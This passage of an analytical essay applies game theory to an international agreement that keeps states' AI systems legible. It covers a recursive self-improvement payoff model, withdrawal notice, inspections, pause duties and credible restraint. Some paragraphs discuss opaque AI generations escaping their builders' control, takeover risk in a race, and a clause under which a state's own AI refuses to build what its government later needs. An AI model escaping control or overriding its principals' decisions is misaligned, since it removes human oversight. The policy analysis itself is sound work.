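| Lead after 10 generations | Gaps shrink | Gaps persist | Gaps grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax paid every generation | 1.4 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Tax paid once | 1.01 | 1.07 | 1.4 |

If gaps grow, even a one-off tax can become a reason to abandon the requirement. Party A may not know which column it is in. Burtsev finds that a system can cross the threshold before any acceleration is visible, and that money and chips can produce fast progress without crossing it. The time it takes to build a successor also limits this kind of growth, which can end when research gets hard enough. Liu and colleagues add that a bigger gain in one generation need not make the next generation arrive sooner.

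*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models two rival economies, each of which maximises its own capability minus some multiple of the other's. If alignment work slows capability growth and nothing restrains the rivals, each cuts that work to the minimum, although both would be better off doing more. But what each side maximises doesn't account for any harm its own AI might do to it.

### Conitzer's game

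The game theorist Vincent Conitzer focuses on that harm in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (November 2026). In his model, two players, who could be companies or countries, each choose whether to start recursive self-improvement. A player who starts gains 1, but each process that either player starts does expected damage r to both.

| | B starts | B refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **A starts** | 1 − 2r each | A gets 1 − r, B gets −r |
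| **A refrains** | A gets −r, B gets 1 − r | 0 each |

Starting changes A's payoff by 1 − r whatever B does, so both players start if r is below 1 and neither does if it is above 1. With r at 1/4, both start and gain 1/2 each. With r at 3/4, both start and get −1/2 each, though each would have gotten 0 if neither had started. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, which arises whenever r is between 1/2 and 1. With r at 3/2, starting lowers a player's payoff even if the other doesn't start.

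Conitzer then supposes that a second process adds no damage to the first, because such processes are either always disastrous or never disastrous. If B has started, A can do no further harm by joining in and might as well take the gain. With r at 3/2, two outcomes are now stable. Either both refrain and get 0, or both start and get −1/2. He compares this to two tenants who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one lights candles anyway, the other may as well too. He thinks both would end up lighting them mainly out of habit, having always lit smaller candles safely. He suggests that the truth about the damage is probably somewhere between the two versions.

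The players in this game choose once, agree on r, suffer equally and gain nothing from each other's success. Conitzer says that treating the choice to start as a single decision is a convenient abstraction, and he doubts that anyone understands the risks well enough to say what r is.

For A and B, starting would mean building an opaque successor, and r would be the expected damage to each state divided by the builder's gain. That ratio can change between generations. Suppose r is 1.5 when they sign, so neither wants to build an opaque system. If the gain rises by 20 per cent per generation and the damage stays the same, r falls to 1.25, then 1.04, then 0.87. After three generations they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma that didn't exist when they signed. If the damage grows faster than the gain, the agreement gets easier to keep. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives some reason to expect the damage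 to grow. It argues that if a race raises the risk of an AI takeover, a feedback loop in which better AIs rapidly build better AIs should raise it too.

A and B also face the choice again at every generation, so B can respond in kind. Take r at 3/4 in the version where damage adds up. A gains 1/4 per generation until B responds, after which both stay opaque and lose 1/2 per generation. Let d be the chance, after each generation, that there will be another in which the rivalry still matters. If B takes n generations to respond, A does better by staying in the agreement when

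d^n > 1/3

| B responds after | A stays if d is above |
|---|---|
| 1 generation | 33% |
| 3 generations | 69% |
| 6 generations | 83% |

A state that expects the next generation of AI systems to be decisive has a d close to zero, so the prospect of even a very fast response from B won't deter it.

### Twelve months' notice

A state can also leave openly. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let a country withdraw on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. During that year it would have to give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips. If it tried to build superintelligence after leaving, the remaining parties could still act against it, using force as a last resort.

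Notice periods in earlier treaties range from 90 days in the Chemical Weapons Convention to two years in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months for an agreement that caps training compute, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long. This period is meant to let members withdraw in time to stay ahead of a country outside the agreement if it starts building.

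Nobody knows how long a generation will take once AI does most of the work. Outside testers were using GPT-6.2 Astra within three months of GPT-6 Astra's release, though a new version number doesn't always mean a new design. The table uses the growth rates from the first example to show how far A could get in a year by cheating instead of giving notice.

| Time per generation | Generations in 12 months | Lead from a year of cheating |
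|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1 | 1.07 |
| 4 months | 3 | 1.23 |
| 2 months | 6 | 1.51 |
| 1 month | 12 | 2.29 |

The faster AI systems produce successors, the harder it is for a state that wants to leave to wait out a year's notice, and the more attractive cheating becomes by comparison. Finke warns that states are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little freedom.

An honest withdrawal could still catch B unprepared. Scher and colleagues propose taking away the departing state's chips, but a legibility agreement leaves A with all its data centres. A could spend the year planning an opaque system and start training it the day the notice expired. The notice period should therefore be at least as long as B would need to develop its own opaque system, and B should be free to start preparing as soon as A gives notice.

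### Detection, pauses and limits on pace

Early detection helps by reducing n, the number of generations before B responds. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) argues that a regime that discovers a forbidden training run only after the state has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". He calls for evidence from the hardware during training, a quick way to challenge suspicious activity, and penalties that increase in steps.

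Under the treaty Scher and colleagues propose, a country would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. It would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours of an order from the treaty's executive council. But the council can order an inspection only by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China. Under the same rule, A could veto an inspection of its own laboratories.

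A duty to pause would stop A2 from designing A3 while the two governments argue about A2. The draft has a similar rule, which requires a country to switch off its chips if inspectors can't get enough assurance about how it is using them. B might abuse a duty to pause by complaining whenever it wanted to slow A down. The draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in one country, so if each stopped A's research for five days, A could lose 100 days a year. One remedy would be to pause B's most comparable system for the same length of time, so that B gained nothing from a false alarm.

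The states could also limit the pace of new generations. *AI breakout time*, a September 2026 post on LessWrong, proposes limiting AI so that a cheat would need two to three years to reach dangerous capabilities. The idea comes from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. Aiming for two to three years leaves room for error, since the real figure might turn out to be one year. Each permitted model speeds up work on the next, so as the permitted models improve, a cheat could close the same capability gap in less time. The authority in charge would therefore need the power to tighten the limits.

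A and B could agree to wait at least six months between generations, so that a year's notice never covered more than about two generations. But a pace limit would also give each party more to gain by defecting. If A secretly built an opaque generation every three months, it would complete four in a year while B completed two, and its lead would be about 2.6 instead of 1.3. So the limit should come with monitoring good enough to catch A within a generation or so.

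A might also abandon the requirement by narrowing what it covers, without cheating or withdrawing. Daley describes a loop in which fear of espionage leads a state to restrict inspectors' access. The agreement's opponents then point to the remaining uncertainty and demand more intrusive checks, which increase the fear of espionage. In early 1963 the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, and the Soviet Union offered three. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed the inspections. A and B would have this argument again with each new generation of systems, and they could end up keeping the agreement but exempting the newest ones.

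### Fear of one's own system

State A might stay because it fears what it would build. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race towards superintelligence or pause, and assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If the states think losing control would be bad enough compared with the benefits of winning, pausing is in each state's own interest. In part of the range below that threshold, both would rather pause together than race together, but neither wants to pause alone.

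Both the advantage and the danger of building opaque systems accumulate over successive generations. If each opaque generation had a 2 per cent chance of escaping A's control, the chance of at least one escape in ten generations would be about 18 per cent. But A's leaders will act on the risk they perceive, and they may perceive less of it after several opaque systems without an accident. Even Pachocki, who has called for shared safety standards, works for a company that released a less monitorable model.

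This fear also supports only part of what B wants. It gives State A a reason to keep its systems legible to its own engineers, but not to let B's inspectors in. A might therefore keep building readable systems and still end B's access to them.

### The value of being believed

Keeping B's inspectors has a separate benefit, which Patell and Guest help to explain in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026). They ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if AI gave it overwhelming superiority. They argue that convincing them would serve American interests, because a rival that expects the worst may attack first. Since rivals are unsure whether such superiority is even possible, a modest increase in their confidence in American restraint could be enough to prevent an attack.

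If A ends the inspections, B loses some of its best evidence about what A's systems are for, and may start preparing for the worst. This gives A a strong reason to continue the inspections while B can still do A serious harm.

A party's promise to keep the requirement becomes less credible as the party becomes more powerful. In Patell and Guest's model, a promise is credible only if a state would lose at least as much as it would gain by breaking it. They point out that overwhelming power could make the gain enormous and the damage to the state's reputation trivial. A government's intentions can also change, especially once dominance is within reach. Making a sacrifice in advance to show restraint doesn't help, because the sacrifice would be the same for an aggressive state, which has even more to gain from appearing restrained.

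One of their speculative remedies is for a state to keep many of its AI chips in another country, use them remotely, and lose them if it broke its commitment. If A had to keep a fixed share of its computing power abroad, it would have more to lose as its systems needed more chips and the temptation to break the commitment grew. A might be strong enough to take the chips back by force, so the host would have to be ready to destroy them. Scher and colleagues mention a harsher version, in which the United States and China could each permanently shut off the other's chip clusters.

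Patell and Guest also consider a self-perpetuating refusal like the one in paragraph 6 of the sample clause, which would make defection impossible if it worked. They expect it to be extremely hard to sustain over many generations, and warn that it could lock in badly chosen principles. If A later had a good reason to leave, such as proof that B was cheating, its own AI might also refuse to build the system A needed in response.
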